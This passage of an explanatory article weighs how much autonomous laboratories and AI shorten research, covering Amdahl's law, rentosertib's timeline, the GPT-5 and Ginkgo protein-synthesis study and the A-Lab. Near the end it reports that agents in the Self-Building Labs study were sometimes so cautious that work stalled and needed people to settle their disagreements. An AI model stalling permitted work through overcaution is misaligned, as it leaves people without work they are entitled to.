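| Progress after 1,000 experiments | 25 units | 154 units |

If experiments are expensive, the small rounds are better because they make six times as much progress with the same 1,000 experiments. The large rounds are better when time is short, but by day ten they have made only about 1.6 times as much progress with ten times the throughput. Halving the cycle time would double the progress per day. Getting the same effect from bigger batches would mean going from 10 experiments a round to nearly 600. Real searches eventually run out of improvements, so the model makes the long campaign look better than it would be, but I expect the diminishing returns to large batches to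 hold fairly widely.

The mobile robot's real advantage over the older semi-automated method is that it returns results more often. Both complete about 100 experiments a day, but the older method runs them as one batch and the robot runs them as six batches of 16. Burger and colleagues note that batches of 100 are a poor fit for Bayesian optimisation, and that smaller batches would greatly reduce the older method's throughput. When they simulated their search on a model fitted to the robot's data, it took 161 experiments on average, or about ten of the robot's batches, to reach 95% of the best activity. With batches of 100, the results of only one batch would have been available by then. The robot's advantage is a little smaller than six to one, because its batches overlap and the software has to choose some of them before the previous results are complete.

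A project can run many experiments in only a few rounds. *Binding‐Site Purification of Actives (B‐SPA) Enables Efficient Large‐Scale Progression of Fragment Hits* reports nearly 6,900 robotic reactions but only six rounds. OpenAI's protein-synthesis tests also took six rounds.

Throughput is the right measure for work that doesn't need many rounds. A company that wants images of cells under a million different treatments, for example, can choose all the treatments in advance. Throughput matters less when the goal is to find an explanation. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". His company sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in saying this, but the need for repeated rounds partly supports his claim. Adding a thousand wells to a round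 helps little unless a person or machine has a better idea of what to put in them.

### Why 2 × 20 × 100 × 3 comes to 100

*Research Acceleration in Self‐Driving Labs* (Delgado-Licona and Abolhasani, 2022) projects that autonomous laboratories could speed up the discovery of materials and molecules by 10 to 100 times. Hebenstreit and colleagues list the components of the speedup as robotics (2 times), active learning (5 to 20), process intensification (up to 100) and continuous operation (2 to 3). Active learning means using results to choose the next experiments, and process intensification means making the reaction step faster or smaller. Multiplying the largest values gives a speedup of 12,000 times, which is 120 times the highest projected speedup.

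The factors don't multiply like this because they apply to different parts of the work. An experiment might involve 20 minutes of preparation, 60 of reaction and 20 of measurement. Making the reaction 100 times faster cuts it to 0.6 minutes, and a robot that prepares samples twice as fast cuts preparation to 10. Measurement still takes 20, so the total falls from 100 minutes to 30.6. The whole experiment is about 3.3 times faster, rather than the 200 times you would get by multiplying the two factors.

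Continuous operation does multiply this speedup, since a machine that works three times as many hours completes three times as many experiments. Active learning does too, because it reduces the number of experiments needed. With all four components, the imaginary laboratory is 33 to 196 times faster, which is much closer to the projection than 12,000 is.

The largest values are also unlikely to occur together. If the extra speed comes from large parallel batches, the software has fewer rounds to learn from, so active learning saves less. A 20-fold saving is more plausible when the software is compared with random selection than with skilled people. With an AF of 1.3, the figure from the one-variable contest with human experts, the imaginary laboratory would be only 8 to 13 times faster. In the group's quantum-dot work three years later, process intensification improved data collection by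 a factor of 12.3, well short of 100.

The choice of baseline can move the result outside the projected range. The mobile robot ran experiments 60 times faster than a person doing one at a time. Multiplied by the median AF of 6, which was measured against mostly random or preset plans, that would make a search 360 times faster. The robot was 1.2 times as fast as the semi-automated method in the same laboratory, and with the same AF a search would be about 7 times faster.

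## Why does a whole project speed up less than its parts?

Making a search 7 times faster may speed up the whole project only a little, because people also have to read the literature, choose a problem, get permission, interpret the results and publish them. If the search took a quarter of the project's time, making it 7 times faster would make the project only 1.27 times faster. Making it 360 times faster would raise that to only 1.33, because the other three quarters would take as long as before.

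### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967. Let a project take time T, and let p be the fraction of it that goes to steps a machine can do s times faster. Those steps used to take pT and now take pT/s, while the other steps still take (1 − p)T. The speedup of the whole project, S, is the old total divided by the new one:

S = T / [(1 − p)T + pT/s] = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

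As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is the highest speedup possible. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. An AI that writes designs 20 times faster makes the whole process 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast one makes it 1.25 times faster. If machines speed up the work that takes 90% of a project's time, the whole project can become at most 10 times faster.

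The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. In real projects, some steps overlap, and speeding up one of them saves no time overall if people still have to wait for another to finish.

In *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022) timed a workflow that searches for catalysts by using computer simulations to estimate how strongly a molecule sticks to a metal surface. Software did six preparation and bookkeeping steps, such as building a model of the surface and collecting the output, 20 to 1,000 times faster than a researcher. But the researcher needed only 49 minutes for all six. The simulations took 67 hours, and the team estimated that stopped jobs waited another nine hours for somebody to notice and deal with them. The six steps took about 1% of the total time, so automating them alone would have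 made the workflow about 1% faster.

The complete workflow still became about 10 times faster, with almost no contribution from the steps that ran 1,000 times faster. The time for each arrangement of a molecule on a surface fell from 72 hours to 20, a 3.6-fold speedup, partly because better starting guesses shortened the simulations and partly because jobs no longer waited for a person. The search algorithm also needed only a third as many candidates as random picking, and multiplying the two gains gives roughly 10.

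Whole fields seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) points out that a computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He also cites estimates that bottlenecks in the median research field are about as strong as Amdahl's formula implies.

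### A three-year project

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biomedical research, but they count separately the time that nothing can shorten:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + fixed time

Their example is an imaginary project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of thinking, which includes reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months at the bench. Three of the bench months are fixed, because cells and animals need time to grow. The model assumes that advanced AI could do the thinking 100 times faster and the other nine months of bench work 25 times faster. The project would then take

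24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

This makes the whole project 10 times faster. Fixed time made up 8% of the original project and makes up 83% of the accelerated one. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Scenario | Thinking (months) | Compressible bench work | Fixed time | Total | Project speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
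| Both 2 times faster | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Only bench work faster (25 times) | 24 | 0.36 | 3 | 27.4 | 1.3 |
| Only thinking faster (100 times) | 0.24 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Both faster (100 and 25 times) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 |
| The same, but with 6 fixed months | 0.24 | 0.24 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

In the last row, three of the nine compressible bench months become fixed. The project's original length and the AI's speed stay the same, but the speedup falls from 10 to 5.6.

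Better AI can't make up for the fixed time. If both factors rose tenfold, to 1,000 and 250, the project with three fixed months would be 11.8 times faster instead of 10, and no AI could make it more than 12 times faster. Once the project takes 3.6 months, cutting one month of fixed time saves more than making all the other work instantaneous, which would save only 0.6 months. The speedup of 10 therefore depends heavily on the assumption of three fixed months. A study that follows patients for a year would have a much lower limit.

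### Where the factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that the AI of early 2025 sped up both thinking and bench work by a factor of about 2. They collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications, most of which fell into a low group or a high group. The low group includes consultants who finished tasks 1.3 times faster with AI, professional writers who were 1.7 times faster, and programmers who were 2.2 times faster according to GitHub, which sells the coding tool they used. AI has improved a lot since the review's cut-off in March 2025, so 2 is probably too low for many thinking tasks now.

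The factor of 100 is based on three comparisons, none of which timed people and AI on the same task. The first compares a program that writes a literature summary in 8 minutes with the 10 to 40 hours that Wikipedia editors say they spend on an article. The second compares a five-minute genetic analysis with the 10 to 12 hours that two university facilities give for that type of job. The third compares the eight hours an AI system took to complete a cycle of research on a computer with the usual 7 to 14 weeks.

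The evidence for a 25-fold speedup in bench work is also mixed. It includes the mobile robotic chemist, a student's anecdote and the projected speedup of 10 to 100 times for autonomous laboratories. Hebenstreit and colleagues call their factors conservative because some reported values are higher. But those values mostly describe single tasks under good conditions, while the model applies its factors to all the thinking and all the compressible bench work in a project.

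Two entries in their review show how much the speedup of one step can differ from that of the whole project. Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers, says it can produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, which is about 90 times faster. Yet by its own figures, the time to publication falls only from 1.96 years to one year. By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if producing data took about half of the original project. SAMPLE, an autonomous laboratory for engineering proteins, took six months to complete a project that would normally take 6 to 12 months, so it was at most twice as fast. The six months included waiting for shipments, and its builders think better planning could cut the total to two months.

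MIT has asked for the withdrawal of a 2024 paper that seemed to offer much better evidence, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper claimed that teams at a large company produced 44% more new materials with an AI tool, as The Decoder reported. MIT made the request in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Without that paper, there are few measurements of how AI affects research as a whole.

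### Waiting for other people

Ethics approval and peer review add to the delays caused by cells and animals. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average times of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. One study they cite found that peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. An AI that did the reviewer's work 100 times faster would cut six hours to about four minutes but hardly shorten the 17 weeks, because nearly all of that time is spent waiting.

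In the 36-month example, approval and publication count as thinking that AI can compress. If ethics approval still took 50 days and review still took 17 weeks, the accelerated project would take about nine months instead of 3.6, and the speedup would be about fourfold. But institutions can change their procedures more easily than researchers can change how fast a cell grows. Researchers can also avoid some of the delay by posting a preprint, which others can read and build on before the review ends.

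Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight biomedical researchers whether the large speedup factors were plausible for a project each had led or coordinated. Those projects had lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one, including about 20 months of running experiments and 14 months of getting the results published. Seven of the eight thought 100 times was too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered thought it was too high for designing experiments. Seven of the eight also thought 25 times was too high for running experiments. They were more optimistic about publication, where five of the eight considered 100 times plausible or too low.

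The panel of eight was very small, and its members only rated each factor on a five-point scale from significant overestimate to significant underestimate, so we can't tell what factors they would have accepted. The size of the error matters a lot, because halving both factors in the example lowers the project speedup only from 10 to 8.6, but lowering both to 5 reduces it to 3.75.

One of the researchers described a delay that the formula doesn't include. Their project had spent 12 months on experiments to optimise the wrong thing. The researcher doubted that an AI of human-level intellect would have avoided the mistake, and noted that a laboratory running around the clock could waste money faster than people do.

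### Rentosertib

In drug development, AI has sped up one stage of a long project. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, is developing rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software ranked possible target proteins, and the top one was TNIK, which nobody had studied as a treatment target for this disease. Other software then designed molecules to block it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a preclinical candidate, the molecule that goes forward to the studies required before human trials.

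The speedup at this stage depends on the baseline. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare the 18 months with a typical five to six years, which makes the work 3.3 to 4 times faster. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that early discovery typically takes 2.5 to 4 years, which makes the work only 1.7 to 2.7 times faster.

After that stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said at a briefing covered by Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The company found the target at the end of 2019. It announced the Phase 3 trial, the large test before approval, in July 2026, and that September it separately announced that it had dosed the first patient. It plans to enrol the last of 320 patients in November 2028, have initial results in December 2029 and possibly win approval in September 2030.

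On this schedule, the path from target to approval takes almost 11 years, and the stage that AI accelerated accounts for 14% of it. If that stage had taken 2.5 to 4 years, Insilico's own baseline, instead of 18 months, and the other stages had stayed the same, the total would be about 12 to 13 years. AI would then have made the whole project 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. With the baseline of five to six years, the speedup would be 1.3 to 1.4 times. All these figures assume that the trial succeeds and stays on schedule.

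Only part of the remaining time is biologically fixed. Each patient takes rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, which faster software can't shorten. But recruiting the patients should take 26 months, more than twice as long. Proffitt reports that the company expects to need about 50 trial sites, so each site has to enrol roughly one patient every four months. Adding sites could shorten recruitment if there are enough eligible patients and the company is willing to pay for them.

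### Getting around the slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that a project's steps stay the same, but AI might make some of them unnecessary. Hebenstreit and colleagues left this out of their model, though they accept that simulations could replace some experiments on cells and animals, and that better predictions could reduce the number of experiments needed. If simulation removed two of the three fixed months in their example, the project would take 1.6 months and the speedup would rise from 10-fold to 22.5-fold.

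Kavalsky and colleagues estimated the gain from a redesign of this kind. They trained a machine-learning model to stand in for their slow simulations by predicting the output. The model had to train on simulation results for about a quarter of the catalysts in a test collection before its typical error fell to 0.1 electronvolts, about the usual gap between such simulations and real measurements. With the time to produce this training data included, the workflow's speedup rose from about 10 times to between 15 and 20 times.

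A substitute doesn't eliminate the slow step at once, because researchers must first run that step often enough to train and test the substitute. They must also decide how much error they can tolerate and have some reason to think the substitute will work for candidates that differ from earlier ones. The catalyst model was trained on simulations and could inherit their errors. For living cells, there is often no reliable simulation to train on, and Hebenstreit and colleagues note that predicting how cells behave remains difficult without extensive experimental data. A quick proxy measurement, such as Ada's pseudomobility, has to meet the same conditions.

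A substitute for a slow experiment can save a lot of time without being good enough to give the final answer. A team might expect to need five rounds of a three-month animal experiment, or 15 months. If a simulation can replace the first four rounds, the team needs animals only to test the final choice, and the wait falls to three months. To skip the last round too, the team would have to trust the simulation enough to accept a result that no experiment has confirmed.

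Rentosertib's earlier Phase 2a trial shows how a short test can guide a project without completing it. It lasted 12 weeks and had 71 patients in four groups. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Insilico Medicine says this result gave it the confidence to start a larger and longer trial. But the groups were too small and the treatment too short to show whether the benefit lasts for a year.

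Choosing better projects may save more time than speeding up the steps of each one. Ren and colleagues point out that choosing the wrong target early often leads to failure in Phase 2 trials years later. Avoiding one such failure could save more time than cutting rentosertib's 18-month discovery stage to zero. If AI picks better targets than people do, its main benefit to drug development could be fewer failed trials, but one drug in Phase 3 isn't enough evidence to tell whether it does.

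A laboratory can also use faster steps to take on more work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this idea to Gustafson's law, which assumes people with more computing power will tackle bigger problems in the same time. Amdahl's law assumes the problem stays the same size. With enough equipment, a laboratory could run ten of the accelerated 36-month projects side by side and finish all ten in 3.6 months, since the fixed periods would overlap. This works well for ten unrelated diseases. If each project needs the previous one's result, the ten take 36 months, including 30 months of fixed time.

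## How much human work remains in an autonomous laboratory?

Running ten projects at once takes more equipment, and somebody has to stock it, maintain it and fix it when it jams. People also build the set-up and make many of the materials, even where software chooses every experiment. Research groups rarely report how many hours this takes. The protein-synthesis study that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks released in February 2026 describes the work in unusual detail. GPT-5 chose the experiments, but people made several changes during the study that probably affected the result.

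### Protein without living cells

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells and growing them. Cell-free protein synthesis uses only the cells' contents. Technicians grow bacteria in advance, break them open and keep the liquid from inside, called lysate, which contains the machinery that reads genes and assembles proteins. They mix the lysate with DNA that encodes the protein, amino acids to build it from, an energy source, salts, and a buffer that keeps the acidity steady. These ingredients interact, so it is hard to predict which mixture will make the most protein.

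In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the mixture with the lowest ingredient cost per gram of protein. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate how much of it a mixture has made. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, each holding 20 microlitres. A plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, which left 72 wells for standards and controls. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots filled the wells, incubated the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

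The six rounds, numbered 0 to 5, took six months and used 480 plates.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people did before or during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Wrote the robots' protocols; changed the stock solutions to reduce dispensing errors |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Bought and added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more data and a rival group's paper |
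| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Retested the best mixtures from round 3, some of them by hand |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Changed how they chose among GPT-5's designs |

The paper gives a total of 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, but the counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, which apparently include plates from outside these rounds.

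The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by a group at Northwestern University. The Northwestern mixture cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams of protein per litre. The new mixture made 3.04 grams per litre, so at $422 per gram a litre must have cost about $1,283. The cost per gram therefore fell because the mixture was 23% cheaper by volume and made 27% more protein.

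The figure of $422 per gram comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, because mixtures usually make more protein in tubes, where they get more oxygen. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre. At the same price per litre, the protein would cost about $4,400 per gram.

### What the people did

Smith and colleagues describe the human role as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of contributions includes much more. Two people wrote the protocols the machines followed. Four wrote the software that checked GPT-5's designs and passed them to the laboratory. Seven built the DNA, eight made lysate and five prepared stock solutions. Eight loaded and unloaded the machines and did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Some people appear in several of these groups, and the paper has 52 authors. It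 doesn't give their hours, and the $422 covers only ingredients, so we can't tell how much labour the system saved.

Some of this work made the experiments usable. In round 0, GPT-5 wrote in its laboratory notebook that wells with the same mixture gave very different results, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average on some plates. Ginkgo's staff tested the dispensing by hand. They diluted some stock solutions so that the machine could measure them more accurately and changed others to stop solids forming, after which the typical variation fell to 17%.

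Without that fix, GPT-5 would have had trouble recognising a good mixture. With four wells per mixture and a variation of 40%, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 28%, so an improvement as large as the final 27% gain in protein would be smaller than the error. With a variation of 17%, the standard error is about 12%, and the same gain is more than twice the error.

People also handled the purchasing. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients and ranked them on request. Staff bought those they could find, but couldn't get most of the enzymes.

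Only 2 of the 480 plates had a fundamental flaw in GPT-5's design. On one, GPT-5 overrode the required amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up too full. On the other, an error in converting units left only glucose and ribose in the wells, so the wells made no protein. This error rate of under 1% applies only to designs that had passed the software check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail that check.

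The rounds also got faster. The last three took about 20 days each, compared with about 40 days earlier, and tested more than 15,000 mixtures in two months. Yet waiting for the protein during a 20-hour incubation takes up only 4% of a 20-day round, so there is a lot of room to shorten the rest. Smith and colleagues don't say how the remaining time divides between robot time, waiting for shared instruments and human work.

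### Who gets credit for the 40%

Performance jumped in round 3, when people changed several things at once. They switched to a different DNA design and a better way of making lysate. They also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed experimental data, and the Northwestern group's paper, which contained the recipe GPT-5 was trying to beat. Any of these could have caused much of the jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also says the simultaneous changes make the gains hard to attribute.

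The prices also cast doubt on how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of the Northwestern recipe, which uses 30% lysate by volume and 8.7 nanomolar DNA. All six of the best mixtures use 25% and 5 nanomolar, exactly the amounts in Ginkgo's standard protocol, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose them. The other ingredients cost $60 per gram of protein in the Northwestern recipe and $26 in the new one, or about $144 and $79 per litre. They account for only $65 of the $393 fall in the price per litre. The remaining five sixths or so came from using less lysate and DNA.

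Using less of these would normally be expected to reduce the amount of protein, but the new mixture made more. GPT-5's choice of ingredients may explain the increase, but so may the better lysate. Running the Northwestern recipe with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA, in the same tubes, would have helped separate the two effects, but Smith and colleagues instead took the recipe's yield from the Northwestern paper.

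The study also did not test a reference strategy, such as random picking or Bayesian optimisation, on the same plates. Without that comparison, GPT-5's acceleration factor can't be calculated, and nobody knows whether a cheaper algorithm would have done as well with the same help.

GPT-5 contributed useful ideas. Before it had access to the Northwestern paper, it suggested ribose, potassium phosphate and a cheaper form of the building blocks for RNA, all of which are in the Northwestern recipe. The lowest cost per gram also fell in every round, including those without new DNA or lysate. Together, people, robots and GPT-5 beat the published record by 40%, but the study can't show how much of that improvement GPT-5 would have achieved without the other changes.

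The result may also be specific to the test protein. The team tried one of its six best mixtures on twelve other proteins. A standard laboratory method detected six of them, and a separate test detected nine. It is hard to say whether this is worse than usual without the Northwestern recipe's results for the same twelve. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system, and that improving protocols and handling reagents required human oversight.

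### Jams, spills and sticky powders

Once a laboratory is running, much of the remaining human work is fixing small problems. Scientific American describes a night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which works with inorganic powders. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out can stop everything. The robots can't always reset themselves, so an alert wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. In the lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

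Stoppages like these reduce the threefold gain from running for 24 hours a day instead of 8. If a laboratory jams at a random moment in the 16 unstaffed hours and stays jammed until morning, it loses eight hours on average. With one such jam every night, the average gain falls to twofold.

Powders are harder to handle than liquids, which pumps and valves can dispense easily (Berkeley Lab, *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future*, 2023). In *Vision-guided adaptive scooping for powder weighing in autonomous chemistry laboratories*, Radulov, Little and colleagues (2026) report that sticky powders clog commercial dispensers and abrasive ones damage their moving parts. They add that people often have to grind coarse powders first and calibrate the machine for each material.

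Their alternative is a robot arm that scoops powder with a spatula, checks with a camera how much it has picked up, and tries again if the amount looks wrong. It then shakes the powder into a vial on a scale. Across seven powders, including salt, flour and pectin, the average error was about 2 milligrams. Someone still has to tell the robot where the containers and tools are, and the team tested the method only on harmless materials.

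Small failures add up because an experiment has many steps. If a run has 250 steps and each works 99% of the time, the chance that the whole run works is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If each step works 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 78%. To have an even chance of 30 successful runs in a row, the laboratory would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 11,000 steps. A robot that looks reliable in a short demonstration may therefore need regular help over a month.

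Some failures are also hard for software to notice. The Acceleration Consortium's *Lab for AI and automation* describes robots' handling of objects as brittle and says they struggle to see transparent or flexible labware. It attributes the lack of true round-the-clock autonomy to these weaknesses and to poor planning for unexpected failures.

### Getting to the first experiment

Much of the human work comes before the first autonomous experiment. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Argonne National Laboratory for solvents in which a charged battery molecule would last a long time. The best solvents took the longest to test because the molecule broke down so slowly in them, and air could ruin the samples.

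The team tried four ways of measuring the breakdown. The first gave reliable results but needed four months of instrument time for 15 combinations. The second was faster, but following more than ten samples at once was difficult, and people had to help interpret the signals. In the third, the sampling needle punctured the seals and let air in. The fourth used a plate reader like those biologists use, which gives less chemical detail but measures many samples together. With two plate readers in a nitrogen-filled glovebox, the laboratory could test 768 samples a week.

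Even then, standard equipment didn't suit the chemistry. Manufacturers make most plates for water-based biology, and one paint solvent began dissolving a polystyrene plate almost immediately. Condensation on the plate seals distorted the readings. A slightly misaligned robot once picked up a whole plate while trying to draw liquid. The figure of 768 samples a week excludes all this development time, which no optimiser could have shortened because there was no reliable measurement yet to optimise.

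A laboratory that reuses the same set-up for years can spread the human work of setting it up over many projects, but it often has to redo much of that work when it changes its research question.

### How long can it run alone?

Operational lifetime is how long a laboratory can keep running. Volk and Abolhasani ask researchers to report it with and without human help, and to separate what a laboratory has done from what it could do in theory. One of their own systems could run for a month without stopping for cleaning, but one ingredient went bad after two days. Its unassisted lifetime was therefore two days, and someone had to make a fresh batch about 15 times during a month-long run. Many laboratories with tiny flow reactors could in theory run almost indefinitely with enough chemicals, but in most studies they have run for only hours.

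By this measure, Ada, the thin-film robot, improved considerably. The first version could run alone for about 2 hours and 20 minutes before it needed restocking, and the later one could run for 20 to 30 hours. The later version took slightly longer per sample, but a person could leave it running overnight.

Unassisted lifetime is a poor measure of how much work people do when they return. A laboratory that needs ten minutes of refilling after a two-day run costs much less to staff than one that needs a day of cleaning. Reporting the hours of human work per hundred experiments would show the difference. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposed an early metric for the human time that automation saves. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) outlined a benchmark that would record human interventions and recovery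 from faults in each run, but they have not yet completed the hardware tests.

Language models have taken over some of the planning between runs, but experts still supervise them. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that systems such as Coscientist "do not establish an unattended general scientist". It also cites a study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in its laboratory work. AutoLabs, an AI program at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot and checks its own work, but it still needs an expert's involvement, Rock-Torcivia reports in *Inside AutoLabs* (2026). Liu and colleagues include the ability to recognize when human help is needed in their definition of autonomy. By that standard, a laboratory that stops and alerts a person when a vial is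 empty is more autonomous than one that continues the run.

### From $500 to $47 million

The price of the equipment varies widely. The University of Toronto's *With AI and robotics, U of T students build 'self-driving' lab* describes a lab that cost less than $500, built with aquarium pumps and parts from a consumer 3D printer. RoboChem, a Dutch system for chemistry in flow reactors, cost more than $50,000, excluding the expensive NMR instrument that identifies the products. Its successor costs about $5,000 and handles more kinds of chemistry, according to the University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex democratisation of the autonomous synthesis robot* (2026). Scientific American reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory installed a $47 million system from Ginkgo.

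These machines do very different work, so their prices don't show which is better value. They do suggest that the price of equipment need not keep a small research group out. Skilled staff may cost more in the long run. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California employs one automation engineer and one microbiologist to run a $1 million set-up for isolating microbes from cattle. If each of them cost $150,000 a year, their combined pay would exceed the price of the equipment in a little over three years.

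### Laboratories that set themselves up

AI may reduce the engineering work too. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, used agents running on GPT-6 Astra to prepare a laboratory for experiments it had never done. A person supplied a scientific goal, photographs of the room and access to the machines' controls. The agents built a simulated copy of the laboratory, worked out which abilities were missing, and practised the necessary movements in the simulation. They refined delicate actions on the actual robot, using cameras and force sensors. Reasoning through every movement was too slow for chemistry, so the agents saved successful sequences as ordinary programs and took over again only when something unexpected happened.

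In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots on a single 96-well plate. It varied three properties of the mixture to give 48 combinations, each in two wells. The agents wrote a pipetting program of 236 commands, and a robot arm moved the plate between machines in 19 stages. Another machine heated the plate to 60 °C and measured its glow for eight hours. Writing these instructions goes considerably beyond the Ginkgo study, where people wrote all the machine protocols and GPT-5 could only fill in the recipes.

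People mixed the stock solutions by hand, pipetted them into the source plate and approved the plan. Ginkgo's staff did much the same preparation. The demonstration also wasn't a closed loop, because the agents didn't use the results to choose another experiment. An obvious next experiment was to try a higher pH or longer heating. Either might have given a better result, because the brightest well was at the highest pH tested and its glow was still increasing at the last measurement.

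One successful plate is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half the time could easily produce one. A second test, on the RoboChem-Flex equipment, provides slightly better evidence. The agents modelled its 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes and predicted to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would arrive, on journeys of 5 to 10 minutes. But in a campaign of ten chemical reactions, one sample failed during preparation and another broke up in the tubing. A person also had to help set the depth of a needle, because the cameras couldn't show it clearly enough.

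The agents even made a missing part, a holder for three vials, which they designed, printed in plastic, and installed with a robot arm. The more ambitious demonstrations, in which robots carry samples between workstations or take a lift to another floor, ran only in simulation.

Bai and colleagues describe the supervision this required. Some machines failed without reporting an error, so the agents couldn't tell something was wrong. Agents sometimes acted on mistaken assumptions or were so cautious that work stalled, and people had to settle disagreements between agents. The study doesn't measure how much engineering time the system saves. Measuring this would require timing specialists and agents on the same new set-up, and counting the hours people spend watching and correcting the agents.

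## How long does it take to find out whether the results are right?

Finding out whether an autonomous laboratory's results are true can take much longer than producing them. The best-known example is the A-Lab, the powder laboratory in Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists objected within days. More than two years later, the team published an *Author Correction* that lowers the count to 36 and no longer presents the compounds as new to science.

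### From powder to verdict

The A-Lab's task was to make compounds that, as far as its databases showed, existed only as calculations. The team chose 58 targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. It selected compounds that should be stable in air, had ingredients that were easy to get, and did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known crystals.

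According to the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature for each target. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, dried the mixture and put it in one of four furnaces, which held up to eight samples each. The samples spent four hours at the final temperature. After the samples cooled, robots ground them and an X-ray instrument scanned each one for eight minutes. If no recipe worked, another algorithm planned new ones based on the by-products. The lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day.

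The X-ray scan shows which crystals a powder contains. Atoms in a crystal form regular layers, and X-rays reflected from the layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. A plot of intensity against angle therefore has peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. A mixture's pattern is the sum of its ingredients' patterns, so somebody has to work out which crystals could add up to it. Several combinations may fit, because different crystals can have almost the same pattern.

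The A-Lab used two programs for this. A neural network first guessed which crystals were present, choosing from known ones with the right elements and the target itself. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which means calculating the pattern these crystals should produce and adjusting their proportions, spacings and grain sizes until it matches the measurement. The usual measure of the mismatch is the weighted profile residual:

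R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

Here yᵢ is the measured intensity at angle i, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ is a weight that gives precise readings more influence. A perfect match scores zero. The refinement also estimates each crystal's share of the sample by weight. If the target's share was more than 50%, the A-Lab recorded a success and stopped working on that target.

Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all of the same lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for lowering R_wp, according to their supplement. They then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it got the proportions about right. The A-Lab's targets contained 33 elements altogether, and many of these targets combined four or five elements in one crystal.

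### Four kinds of error

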